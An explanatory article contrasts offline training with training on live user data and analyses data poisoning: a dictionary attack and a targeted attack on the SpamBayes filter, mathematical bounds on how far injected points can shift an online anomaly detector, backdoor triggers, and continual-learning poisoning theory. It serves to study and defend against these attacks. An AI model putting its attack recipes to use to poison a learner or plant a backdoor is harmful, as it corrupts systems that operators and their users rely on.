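# Offline Training, Field Training and the Risk of Learning from Untrusted Data

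## How training in the field differs from training offline

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training runs examples through the model and changes those numbers a little at a time to improve its outputs. Training often continues after release in models that people use daily, such as those that rank videos, pick advertisements and sort email. These models learn from their own users' data, whereas textbooks usually describe training that ends before anyone uses the model.

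Offline training is training on a dataset that the developer fixes before training starts. The developer can inspect the data, train on it, test the result on held-out examples, and then freeze the model. Field training is any change to a model's parameters based on data the deployed system receives in use, such as clicks, corrections, sensor readings, and messages that people report as junk. It keeps a model current, but it also gives everyone who can send data to the system some influence over how the model behaves for everyone else, and the operator often doesn't know who these people are. Untrusted data is data whose author the operator cannot vouch for. Poisoning means supplying training data chosen to make the model err in a way that suits the supplier.

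### Neighbouring terms

Four other terms turn up in the same discussions, and writers do not use them consistently.

An online learner receives data one item or small batch at a time and updates its parameters before it sees the next. "Online" here does not refer to the internet. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, write the rule as θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, zₜ), where θₜ is the current parameters, zₜ is the new item and F is the learning procedure. Their toy example is a learner that estimates an average. Without its correction term, the rule is θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + ηzₜ, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards each new item.

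The same kind of algorithm can run on a stored dataset. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, goes through a fixed dataset in small batches and updates the model after each one. This is still offline training, because the developer had the whole dataset before the first update.

Incremental learning means adding to an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Continual learning is nearly the same thing, but emphasizes keeping old abilities while adding new ones. Neither term specifies where the data comes from. Hou, Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) that classical continual learning mostly happens in a dedicated stage before deployment. A researcher trains the model on one prepared task after another, with no input from strangers.

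Test-time training changes a model's weights while it is answering. Hou and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary computation at answer time by whether any change persists. A model that tries twenty solutions and keeps the best uses more computation on one question, but its weights stay the same. TTRL changes the weights by rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. Other methods change only temporary weights that hold the contents of one long document. Both kinds of method count as field training, since weights change in response to data from use, but a change that is discarded after the document is much less worrying than one that stays.

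### From a frozen model to an update after every item

Real systems fall at many points between a model that never changes and one that changes constantly. *Inherit4Rec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems (the programs that choose what to show each user), gives the general case as Cₜ₊₁ = U(Cₜ; Bₜ₊₁). C is a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's parameters and, in this paper, the state of the training procedure. B is the batch of clicks, views and purchases from the latest time window, and U is the update. Much of the difference between deployed systems comes from the length of that window.

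A developer that retrains every few months on logged conversations has a window of months between collecting the data and training on it. This closely resembles offline training and can have the same main advantage, which is that people have time to read samples of the logs and remove bad data. The delay helps very little if nobody reads the logs.

Shorter windows leave no time to read the data. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor's coding model, Composer, received a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Recommendation systems update even faster. According to *Rec-Distill* (2026), industrial systems usually train in batches on stored data first, which improves the model quickly, and then on a stream of new user interactions, with a delay of minutes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation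 Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, measured a production system at ByteDance, the Chinese company that built TikTok. Within ten minutes, training had changed more than 10% of the parameters in the system's embedding tables, which represent users and items.

At the far end, a system updates after each item. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies such a detector for network attacks. The detector keeps the average of the traffic it has accepted and raises an alarm at anything too far from that average. Every accepted item moves the average a little, and with it the boundary of what counts as normal.

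### Where an update lands

The schedule governs how fast a bad item takes effect. How many people it reaches depends on which parameters the update changes.

An update to weights that all users share affects all of them. The main alternative is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen model, which the operator can remove without changing the model. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix and trains only those two. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, thin matrices of width 8 hold about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix. This makes it practical to keep one adapter per user, so that someone who feeds the system bad data mostly harms their own copy. An operator can also discard the adapter after each session, along with any damage to it.

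An adapter does not guarantee this kind of isolation. Yu and colleagues' system, LiveUpdate, trains adapters on the machines that answer requests, using recent interactions from many users. The adapters are small and removable, but their effects are still shared among users.

In federated learning, each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, trains on its own data and sends a model update to a server, which combines the updates into one shared model. The server does not need to see the data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a dishonest participant can send a malicious update directly instead of tampering with its data. NIST calls this model poisoning, and inspecting the data does not help prevent it.

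An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks with tools, may also write facts about a user or lessons from past jobs into a file and read them back later. Hou and colleagues count such memory as part of the "harness" around the model, along with reusable skills and the rules in its prompt, all of which can grow while the weights stay the same. A false note can do harm for as long as the agent keeps reading it, but a person can open the file and delete the line without changing the model. Nobody can remove a single conversation from the weights in this way once the model has been trained on it. However, material stored outside the model can later enter the weights. Hou and colleagues describe a method, SKILL0, that first collects skills outside the model and later trains them into its parameters, at which point a bad note would become bad training data.

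### Why anyone trains in the field

The first reason is concept drift, a change over time in the pattern the model has to learn. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an advertising system from the video company Kuaishou, explains that in live-stream shopping the scene or the products on offer can change within minutes. The new system raised revenue by 16.1% over the old one, but the two differ in several ways, so the gain can't all be attributed to fresh training. The ByteDance data shows the effect of updates more directly. When Yu and colleagues replayed a large trace of real use, accuracy fell quickly while the model went without updates and recovered sharply after each one. They also cite industry findings that delays of more than five minutes measurably reduce user engagement. The differences are often fractions of a percentage point, but at this scale they can still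 mean millions in revenue.

Drift is slower in a factory, but machines produce so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining from scratch for each new product is often infeasible. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) used Bosch data on 25 product configurations introduced over five years. Methods that updated the existing model while preserving what it had learned about older products cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives tested.

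A second reason is that training conditions differ from conditions of use, even if the world doesn't change. Engineers can build a realistic copy of a programmer's computer for a coding model to practise on, but simulating the programmer is harder. Jackson and colleagues say this is why learning from real sessions is attractive.

Despite these gains, training in the field can make a model forget what it learned earlier. A neural network stores its abilities in overlapping sets of parameters, so an update that improves one task can change parameters that another task depends on. When the loss is severe, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedies are to mix old examples in with the new ones (replay), to penalise changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, or to give new tasks separate parameters. In one replay experiment that Hou and colleagues review, a small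 share of old text and a carefully chosen learning rate let models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters learn new material with almost no loss on the old. Without such precautions, a model can lose behaviour that its operator badly wants to keep. Tests with TRACE, a benchmark also covered in their survey, showed that training a language model on a sequence of new tasks eroded its safety behaviour as well as its general ability.

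No method seems to avoid the trade-off between learning new things and retaining old ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on language models. Prompt-based methods learned new tasks quickly but overwrote old abilities. Methods based on distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, retained old knowledge but were less able to absorb updates. Online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards as it goes, handled changing facts best but did worse when the rewards were noisy, as they are when they come from real users.

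The balance between adapting and forgetting also affects security, although engineers seldom choose it for that reason. In the toy average above, the learning rate η determines both how fast the estimate follows an honest change in the data and how far one planted item can move it. Lowering η reduces the effect of a planted item but also slows the response to honest changes. Even a more sophisticated learner cannot always follow the honest changes and ignore the planted ones, because drift and poisoning can, provably, be indistinguishable from the data alone.

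### The two ways side by side

| | Offline training | Field training |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data? | The developer, from sources it chose, which may include material by strangers on the web | Users, devices and anyone else who can reach the system |
| Can someone inspect it first? | Yes, though for very large datasets people can read only samples | Only if the schedule leaves time. With updates every few minutes, automatic checks are the most anyone can manage |
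| Does a fixed test set still mean anything? | Yes, while the world still resembles the test set | Only for the checkpoint that took the test. Each update calls for a new run, and drift makes the questions stale |
| How soon does a bad item affect users? | At the next release | At the next update, which may be weeks or milliseconds away |
| Can the operator undo the effect? | Yes, by removing the item and training again, or by returning to an older release | By rollback, meaning a return to a checkpoint from before the item arrived, if one exists and the operator knows the date. Everything useful learned since then goes as well |

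Offline training also carries a risk of learning from untrusted data. NIST warns that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. Developers can fix a dataset before training, but they can't inspect it properly if it is too large to read.

Field training has one advantage over offline training. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) contrasts two cases. In the first, a spam filter initially trained on clean mail is being retrained, so the operator knows which batch is new and can compare it with the clean mail. In the second, the filter's first training set contains poison, which is already mixed in with everything else. The advantage depends on the original data having been clean, and it shrinks once the operator merges new batches into the old data and loses track of which is which.

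### What an attacker can do, and what for

Kloft and Laskov describe the attacker in file-system terms, as having "append" permission but not "write" permission. The attacker can add new items to the stream, as any user can, but cannot alter or delete what the operator has stored, or edit the model. The attacker also doesn't always control the label, which marks a training example as, for instance, spam or not spam. When someone uploads a file to a malware-scanning service, they choose the file, but antivirus tools label it.

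Kloft and Laskov assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows both the algorithm and the current state of the model. They cite the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its workings are public. They also point out that someone who can listen to the same network traffic as the detector can train a close copy of the model. Bose and colleagues make a similar assumption because they want limits that hold against any attacker. Such results are deliberately cautious and may overstate what an ordinary spammer could do.

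Some attackers want to degrade a model's overall performance until it is so unreliable that people switch it off. Others want one chosen error, such as classifying a particular piece of malware as harmless, and leave everything else unchanged. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger, such as a certain phrase or a small patch in an image, and then gives the answer the attacker picked. NIST observes that general degradation usually shows up in routine measures of accuracy. The narrower attacks are harder to notice because they affect few inputs, and NIST calls targeted poisoning notoriously difficult to defend against.

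A backdoor attack requires the attacker to influence the training data and later also the input that carries the trigger. This takes two separate break-ins if the model was trained once in a laboratory, but an ordinary account may be enough for both if the model runs in a public service that learns from its users.

Finally, field training lets an attacker adapt while the model is learning. A static attacker chooses all the poisoned data before training begins, while a dynamic attacker watches how the model changes and chooses each poisoned item accordingly. A single run of offline training gives the attacker nothing to watch until it is over, but in field training the attacker can follow the changes through the updated model's answers. Bose and colleagues cite earlier work showing that dynamic attackers can do significantly more damage, and note that previous proofs of robustness dealt with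 attackers who could not adapt during training.

### One example: a spam filter

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a case in which an organisation filters all its staff's email with SpamBayes, a free spam filter that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times by then. Because spam changes, the organisation retrains the filter every week or so on incoming mail.

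The attacker sends an email containing a long list of ordinary English words. In the simplest version, the list is an entire dictionary of 98,568 words. A member of staff sees that the email is junk and reports it as spam. The report is correct, so a check for wrong labels would not flag it.

At the next retraining the filter breaks every message into words and counts them. The raw spam score of a word w is

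P(w) = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of the spam in the training set that contains the word, and h is the share of the legitimate mail that does. A score near 1 marks a word typical of spam. The filter then pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, so that one or two sightings do not count for too much.

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind. The word "scaffolding" occurs in 10 legitimate messages and no spam, so its raw score is 0. Then 101 dictionary emails arrive, about 1% of the total. The word has now appeared in 101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.91. The score of a common word rises much less. A word that occurs in 500 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages goes from 0.17 to 0.28. The attack mostly affects the scores of uncommon words, the names and technical terms that used to identify a message as real business.

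The filter scores each new email between 0 and 1 by combining the scores of the words that best indicate whether it is spam. By default, it sends emails scoring up to 0.15 to the inbox, labels those above 0.9 as spam, and labels the rest "unsure". Because so many ordinary words now look suspicious, the filter labels more genuine mail as "unsure" or spam. Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection of real email and found that after 101 attack messages were added to 10,000 others, most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on.

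The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because dictionary emails are very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined. An operator who looked at message length would have a fair chance of noticing the attack.

The narrower attack is harder to spot because mail on other subjects may be unaffected, which gives the rest of the staff little reason to complain. For example, a contractor who wants a rival's bid to disappear sends spam that mentions the rival's company name, products and employees. In tests on 20 target emails, with 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

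Both versions are static because the attacker writes the mail in advance. A contractor with a friend inside the organisation could attack more effectively by sending a trial bid after each weekly retraining, asking the friend which folder it landed in, and using the answer to write the next batch of spam.

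## Mathematical analysis: how far injected data can move a learner

The tests on SpamBayes measured what particular attacks did to one filter, so they can't rule out a more efficient attack that nobody has tried. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments can never establish a security guarantee, because security concerns what an attacker might do as well as what happens on average. They also doubt that any useful proof could cover every learner and every attack, so they analyze one learner and one attack.

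The learner is the network anomaly detector from the introduction. It turns each request to a web server into a list of numbers, treated as a point x in a high-dimensional space. The detector accepts x if it lies within a distance r of c, the mean of past points, and does not learn from points it rejects.

The radius stays fixed throughout. In practice an operator sets it by hand after looking at false alarms, and Kloft and Laskov note that if the detector learned its own radius, attackers could poison that too. They also assume that the detector starts from clean data.

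The attacker's target, such as a request that exploits a flaw in the server, lies outside the accepted region. The attacker first sends other requests that the detector accepts. Each moves the mean slightly towards the target, until the region covers the target and the real attack goes through without an alarm.

### Two ways to update the mean

Suppose the detector starts with n clean points. If it keeps every point forever, the i-th new point joins a mean of n + i points, so the new mean c′ is

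c′ = c + (x − c) / (n + i)

Each point counts for a little less than the one before it. The alternative is a window that always holds n points, so that an old point has to leave whenever a new one arrives:

c′ = c + (x − x_old) / n

There are several ways to choose x_old. The easiest to analyse is the average-out rule, which subtracts the current mean instead of any actual stored point:

c′ = c + (x − c) / n

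This is the moving average from the introduction, with a learning rate of 1/n.

A window lets the mean follow drift in honest traffic. Suppose that traffic shifts a little, to a new average that the detector still accepts. With n = 1,000, the average-out mean covers 90% of the distance to the new average after about 2,300 requests. A mean that keeps every point needs 9,000 requests if it starts with 1,000 points, and nine million if it starts with a million.

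### The attacker's best point

Any point the detector accepts can be written as x = c + b, where c is the mean and b has length at most r. Substituting this into the updates shows that the mean moves by b/(n + i) if the detector keeps every point, and by b/n under average-out.

Only movement towards the target helps the attacker. Let a be a vector of length 1 pointing from the original mean to the target. The useful part of the step is b · a, which equals the length of b times the cosine of the angle between b and a. This is largest when b is as long as possible and points straight at the target, so b = ra. The best point is therefore on the edge of the accepted region, on the line towards the target. The detector would reject anything further out, and a point elsewhere on the edge would push the mean partly sideways.

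Each update moves the whole region, so the next point can lie slightly further out than the last. The largest possible gain at each step doesn't depend on how far the mean has already moved, so taking the largest step every time is also the best plan for the whole attack.

### Full control of the traffic

Let D be the distance that the mean has moved towards the target, measured in radii. Suppose for now that the attacker sends all the traffic. If the detector keeps every point, the k-th attack point adds 1/(n + k) to D, and after i points

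D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)

Each term is smaller than the area under the curve 1/t between n + k − 1 and n + k. The sum is therefore smaller than the whole area from n to n + i, which is ln(n + i) − ln(n). This gives

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

which matches the bound that Kloft and Laskov derive from the harmonic series. Turned around, it means that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, so the cost grows exponentially with the distance. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit that paper and earlier work by Nelson with the first analysis of the detector, which grew out of efforts to design systems for catching viruses and intrusions.

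Under the average-out rule, every attack point adds the same amount, 1/n, so D = i/n and the attacker needs only nD points. For n = 1,000, the numbers of attack points needed compare as follows.

| Distance to move the mean | Attack points needed if the detector keeps every point | Attack points needed with a window of 1,000 (average-out) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | about 200 | 180 |
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
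| 2 radii | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

A detector that forgets old data can follow drift, but an attacker can also move it easily. Kloft and Laskov call the 2006 result surprisingly optimistic, and object that a detector that never discards anything loses the ability to adapt, which was the reason for updating it. They suggest a large window as a compromise, though doubling the window size n doubles both the effort an attacker needs and the detector's lag behind legitimate changes.

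The first row of the table is the most relevant to their own tests, where no exploit lay more than 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. At that distance, keeping every point increases the number of attack points needed by only about a tenth. Keeping every point would still help, but mainly because n keeps growing. After a million honest requests, the same move would take nearly 200,000 attack points.

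The attacker can move the mean any distance because the accepted region moves with it. If the region stayed centred on the original mean, even an attacker with full control could not move the mean by more than one radius. Bose and colleagues keep the set of permitted poison fixed in their analysis. However, a detector with a fixed region would eventually reject legitimate traffic that had drifted out of it.

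### Choosing which old point to discard

An operator might hope that a better choice of x_old would make the window safer. Kloft and Laskov looked at three other rules.

Random-out removes a stored point at random. On average this has the same effect as subtracting the mean, so the expected displacement is again i/n.

Oldest-out removes the point that has been in the window longest. Calculation shows that an attacker can move the mean noticeably further under this rule than under average-out with the same number of points. Kloft and Laskov treat the two rules as similar, and under both the number of points the attacker needs is proportional to n. But average-out subtracts the current mean, which the attacker has already shifted, while oldest-out first removes honest points from before the attack. After n attack points, the mean has moved about 1.7 radii instead of 1, and its speed then approaches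 twice the average-out speed.

Nearest-out removes the stored point closest to the new one. This looks more promising, because a new attack point tends to replace an earlier attack point nearby, which hardly moves the mean. To find the best attack point, the attacker now has to take each stored point in turn, find the best position that is closer to it than to any other stored point, and then pick the replacement that moves the mean furthest.

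Kloft and Laskov found a sequence of such steps too hard to analyse, so they simulated it with 100 clean points and 500 attack points in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions. The mean again moved at a steady rate. In few dimensions it moved about as slowly as a mean that never discards points, but in many dimensions it moved faster than under the average-out rule.

The 2010 version of Kloft and Laskov's paper gives a rough geometric reason. With n stored points in d dimensions, the gain from one replacement is about n^(−1/d) radii, before dividing by n. For 100 points, this is a tenth of a radius in 2 dimensions and 95% of a radius in 100 dimensions, because even nearest neighbours are far apart in a high-dimensional space. Real web requests varied in about 250 dimensions, so nearest-out would protect a web server very little.

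### The ceiling when some of the traffic is honest

A server with real visitors also receives honest requests, which pull the mean back. Suppose each arriving point is hostile with probability v and honest otherwise, and that honest points are centred on the original mean, where D = 0. Kloft and Laskov analyse this case for the average-out rule.

When the mean has moved by D, a hostile point lies one radius ahead of it, while an honest point lies on average D radii behind. The expected change in D with each arrival is therefore

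[v − (1 − v)D] / n

At first D is 0 and nothing opposes the attacker. As D grows, the hostile push stays the same and the honest pull gets stronger, until the two balance at v = (1 − v)D. The mean stops advancing at

D = v / (1 − v)

This is the ratio of hostile points to honest ones. An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the mean by about 0.053 radii, one who sends 20% by a quarter of a radius, and one who sends half by a full radius. If the target lies further outside the original region than the attacker can move the mean, the attack should fail however long it goes on.

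The mean can get close to the ceiling quickly. Kloft and Laskov's formula for the expected displacement after i arrivals, counting honest and hostile points together, is

D = [v / (1 − v)] × [1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i]

With v = 5% and n = 1,000, the mean is halfway to the ceiling after about 730 arrivals, only about 36 of which are hostile.

Once honest visitors are present, the window length n affects how fast the attacker can move the mean, but not how far. A mean that keeps every point has the same ceiling, but in this example it would take about 10,300 arrivals to get 90% of the way there, compared with 2,400 for the windowed mean.

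The ceiling applies to the average over many runs. In a single run, several hostile points may arrive close together and push the mean past it. Kloft and Laskov prove that this variation vanishes as the window grows, and a simulation with a window of 100,000 points matched the formula closely. The ceiling is less reliable for a single run with a small window.

The derivation also leaves out drift, since the average of honest traffic is held constant. If that average moves, the ceiling moves with it, and the attacker can push the mean v/(1 − v) radii beyond the new honest average. An honest shift toward the target therefore reduces the distance the attacker has to push the mean.

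### When the detector rejects honest traffic

The analysis so far assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, no matter where the mean has moved. Kloft and Laskov admit that this assumption is artificial. As the accepted region shifts, honest points on the far side fall outside it, so the detector stops learning from the points that were pulling the mean back hardest.

Rejecting honest requests can let the attacker move the mean further, which causes more rejections. Suppose the attacker sends 20% of the traffic and the detector comes to reject half of the honest requests. Hostile points then make up a third of the data it learns from, and the ceiling rises from 0.25 to 0.5 radii. The true figure would be higher, because the remaining honest points tend to lie on the attacker's side. If the mean moves more than two radii from its starting point, the detector rejects all the original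 honest traffic, and the attacker regains full control.

An operator can prevent this by watching the false alarms. In Kloft and Laskov's model, the system returns to its original safe state once the detector rejects more than a share α of honest points. Up to that limit, at most a share α of honest points stops pulling, and their absence shifts the average of the rest by a limited amount. The expected displacement then satisfies

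D ≤ [v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

For v = 5% and α = 0.5%, the right-hand side is 0.058, compared with 0.053 before. The limit on false alarms keeps the ceiling close to v/(1 − v) but doesn't lower it. The proof also requires honest traffic to be spread symmetrically along the line of the attack, which may not be true of real traffic.

The rule has practical drawbacks. Someone has to work out which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new traffic until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, perhaps for 24 hours, and only then training on it, so the detector can no longer update after every item. Drift in legitimate traffic also causes false alarms, so the rule may halt learning just when the detector most needs to adapt. An attacker who only wants to stop the updates could also try to trigger the rule. Kloft and Laskov do not analyze attacks that work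 by causing false alarms.

### Tests on real web traffic

To check the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and drew a random sample of 2,950. For attacks, they used 69 instances of 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether computer systems can be broken into. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

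The first test gave the attacker full control of a nearest-out detector trained on 250 clean requests. To get an exploit accepted, the attacker had to overwrite 5 to 88 points, equivalent to 2% to 35% of the training set's size. The mean moved about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts.

Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower progress to the difficulty of building real requests. The mathematics yields an ideal list of numbers, but many such lists don't correspond to any possible string of bytes. They worked around this by joining pieces of genuine requests. An attacker could hide the result in a part of the request that the server ignores, but the requests become long, which an operator might notice.

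An attacker who controls only part of the traffic needs a larger share of it for exploits that lie farther outside the accepted region. With 1,000 clean training requests, the 20 exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside that region. Setting v/(1 − v) equal to these distances, where v is the attacker's share of the traffic, gives required shares of 5.5% to 15.2%.

The results of simulated attacks on an average-out detector were close to these predictions. For the most distant exploit, which targets a flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server, the predicted share is 15.2%. The attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. For the nearest exploit, with a predicted share of 5.5%, it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. However, the simulation drew honest requests from a fixed pool, so it provides little evidence of how well the formula would work if honest traffic were drifting.

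Kloft and Laskov think sending this much traffic to a highly visible site could be too expensive. But sending it to a quiet site would be easy. The traffic they recorded averages about 14,500 requests a day, so even the most distant exploit would have needed only about 2,600 hostile requests a day, or one every 33 seconds.

The detector started with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and they judged that limiting the rate to 0.5% would avoid disrupting normal operation. The predicted shares remained accurate at that limit, so the limit gives little protection against someone who can send enough traffic to reach a nearby exploit.

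### What does not carry over to neural networks

The ceiling exists because every honest point pulls the same mean back towards where it started. An ordinary request for a web page counteracts the attack even if it is unrelated to the exploit. In a neural network, by contrast, an honest example mainly corrects the model's behaviour on similar inputs. If an attacker plants a backdoor with a trigger that never occurs in honest data, honest examples may do little to remove it. The attacker's progress then need not stop at v/(1 − v), or at any other level that depends only on the share of hostile data.

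Distance is also a poor measure of harm in a network. The detector makes a new mistake only when its region has moved far enough to cover the target, so limiting its movement limits the damage. But a network's parameters can move far with little effect on its answers, or move slightly and change an important one. An operator can cap the size of each update but cannot tell from the cap alone which answers will change.

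The best attack on the average-out detector is known exactly, so a defender can calculate the worst case. No one has a general formula for the most damaging sequence of examples to feed a network. Experiments can show that a certain attack works, but if an attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

The mathematics also covers some detectors more complicated than a plain ball. A technique called a kernel lets the same algorithm draw an irregular boundary by measuring distances in an abstract space instead of between the original inputs. The bounds still hold there, although the best attack point may not correspond to any input that a person could send. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* calls this a strong disadvantage for the attacker, who has no practical access to the abstract space. Kloft and Laskov accept that they overestimate what the attacker can do here, but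 reply that only an underestimate would be a problem in a security analysis.

Proofs for other learners still cover only a few cases. Bose and colleagues can compute limits for means and for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, but they leave broader kinds of learner to future work.

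## Mathematical analysis: when safe updating can and cannot be guaranteed

Kloft and Laskov's upper bound of v/(1 − v) assumes that the distribution of honest traffic does not change. But operators train in the field because honest data does change, and an attacker can imitate those changes. Every learner, however well designed, therefore has a minimum error.

### Two worlds, one stream

Suppose a video site tracks what share of its viewers like a certain kind of clip. The share has been 40% for months, but then it rises to 43% among incoming votes.

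In one possible world, tastes have changed and 43% of viewers now like the clips. In another, still only 40% like them, but 5% of the votes come from fake accounts that always vote yes. The honest votes contribute 0.95 × 40 = 38 percentage points and the fake ones add 5, for a total of 43. If the fake votes arrive at random moments, each vote in both worlds is a yes with probability 0.43, regardless of earlier votes, so the two streams are statistically identical.

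A learner that sees only the stream therefore reaches the same estimate θ in both worlds. Let μ be the old true value and Δ the size of the apparent move. The error is |θ − (μ + Δ)| if tastes changed and |θ − μ| if they did not. The two possible true values are Δ apart, so these errors add up to at least Δ, and one of them must be at least Δ/2, which here is 1.5 percentage points. The designer can choose in which world the learner will be wrong, but neither more votes nor a better algorithm can bring the larger error below this bound.

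The argument has four premises:

- The attacker controls enough of the stream to imitate the move. With 5% of the votes, nobody can fake a rise from 40% to 50%.
- The move could really happen. If the operator knows that tastes never shift by more than one point in a week, a sudden jump of three points gives the attack away.
- The learner has to give an answer.
- The stream is the only evidence.

A trusted outside source removes the last premise and leaves the others in place. Suppose the operator also polls viewers it has recruited itself, whom the attacker cannot reach. About 43% of them like the clips if tastes have changed, and 40% if not. Telling these two worlds apart takes about 2,900 answers, if the operator accepts a 5% risk of error in each. The answers also have to be recent, because a clean dataset from before the change would show 40% in both worlds and so couldn't reveal whether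 tastes have changed since. Experimenters have also measured this failure to tell lies from real updates.

### Learning from one task after another

A version of the same problem appears in continual learning, where each task brings a new dataset. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study learners that limit forgetting through regularisation, a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters. After task t, the new parameters wₜ are the w that minimises

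Lₜ(w) + ½‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²

where Lₜ is the average loss on the new task. A matrix Hₜ sets how heavily the second term counts in each direction, so the learner can protect the parameters that earlier tasks relied on. A well-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC).

Hu and Duan classify attacks by three properties. An attack is frequent if it poisons a constant share of the tasks, and infrequent if the number of poisoned tasks stays finite however long training goes on. It is bounded if the permitted size of each poisoning grows more slowly than the number of tasks T. It is shifted if the changes to the data have a nonzero average, and non-shifted if they are noise that cancels out over time.

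| How often | How large | Does it shift the average? | Can the model still converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with a check that rejects suspicious tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Yes, and faster with a suitable penalty |

To converge, the model's error has to approach that of the best possible model as tasks accumulate. The proof for the first row needs only a single parameter. Let each task be one noisy measurement yₜ of a true number w*. The update is then a moving average,

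wₜ = cₜwₜ₋₁ + (1 − cₜ)yₜ

where cₜ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the penalty. The attacker adds the same amount Δ to every measurement. If m₀ is the error at the start, the expected error after T tasks is

m_T = Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T)(m₀ − Δ)

If the product in brackets shrinks to zero, the starting error disappears and the learner settles at a distance Δ from the truth. Otherwise, some of the starting error remains permanently, even without an attack. A penalty strong enough to hold off the attacker also prevents learning.

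The second row includes attacks that only add noise. Averaging T equally noisy measurements cuts the variance to 1/T of its original size at best, so an attacker can cancel the benefit by increasing the noise variance in proportion to T. This requires increasingly extreme data, so in practice a simple limit on the range of inputs should stop it.

In the first-row proof, every task is poisoned. This counts as a constant share under Hu and Duan's definition, but it is weak evidence about a learner that meets 5% poisoned tasks and 95% clean ones. The theorem also covers only regularisation methods, not replay of stored examples. Replay would not help in the proof's case, because the stored examples would carry the same shift. No other method would help either, by the two-world argument, because the whole stream would look like one from a world whose true number is w* + Δ. When only some tasks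 are poisoned, replay at least has clean examples to draw on.

### Comparing neighbouring tasks

An obvious defence is to reject any task that moves the parameters unusually far. However, a large step can mean that a poisoned task is pulling a good model away, or that an honest task is pulling a poisoned model back. Hu and Duan's task-to-task check gets around this by combining the last two steps so that the model's earlier state cancels out. For the single parameter above, with c held constant, the score is proportional to

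|(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − c(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂)| = (1 − c)|yₜ − yₜ₋₁|

The right-hand side contains only the two latest measurements. Suppose that c is 0.9 and that the truth and the estimate are both 0. A poisoned measurement of 10 moves the estimate to 1, and two honest measurements of 0 then lower it to 0.9 and 0.81. The scores for the three measurements are 1, 1 and 0, so the last honest task passes even though the model it updates is still corrupted.

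When the score is too high, the system discards both of the latest updates because it cannot identify which of the two tasks was poisoned. An isolated attack therefore also causes the system to discard the update from an honest task.

Hu and Duan prove that the check works for linear regression when the attacker alters labels but not inputs. If K of the T tasks are poisoned, the upper bound on the final error is proportional to K²/T, so keeping the same bound with twice as many poisoned tasks requires four times as many tasks overall. If K is a constant share of T, the bound grows with T and doesn't guarantee a small error.

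The proof also assumes that every task has the same true parameters, which means no drift. A sudden genuine change would produce a high score, and the system would throw away the first tasks that showed it. But an attacker who shifts every task equally, or increases the shift gradually, leaves neighbouring tasks looking alike.

Hu and Duan tested the check on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs. They split each collection into 100 tasks of 500 images and poisoned ten of the tasks. For CIFAR-100, a frozen network turned every image into 768 numbers, the learner trained a single linear layer on top, and the attacker added 10 to each of those numbers. The check caught all the attacks in both collections. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

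These results don't directly test the theorem, because the proof covers altered labels and the CIFAR-100 attack altered inputs. It was also a crude attack, with the same large shift each time and no attempt to stay below the alarm threshold. A more useful finding for operators is that test accuracy gave no clear sign of the attacks, while the score peaked sharply.

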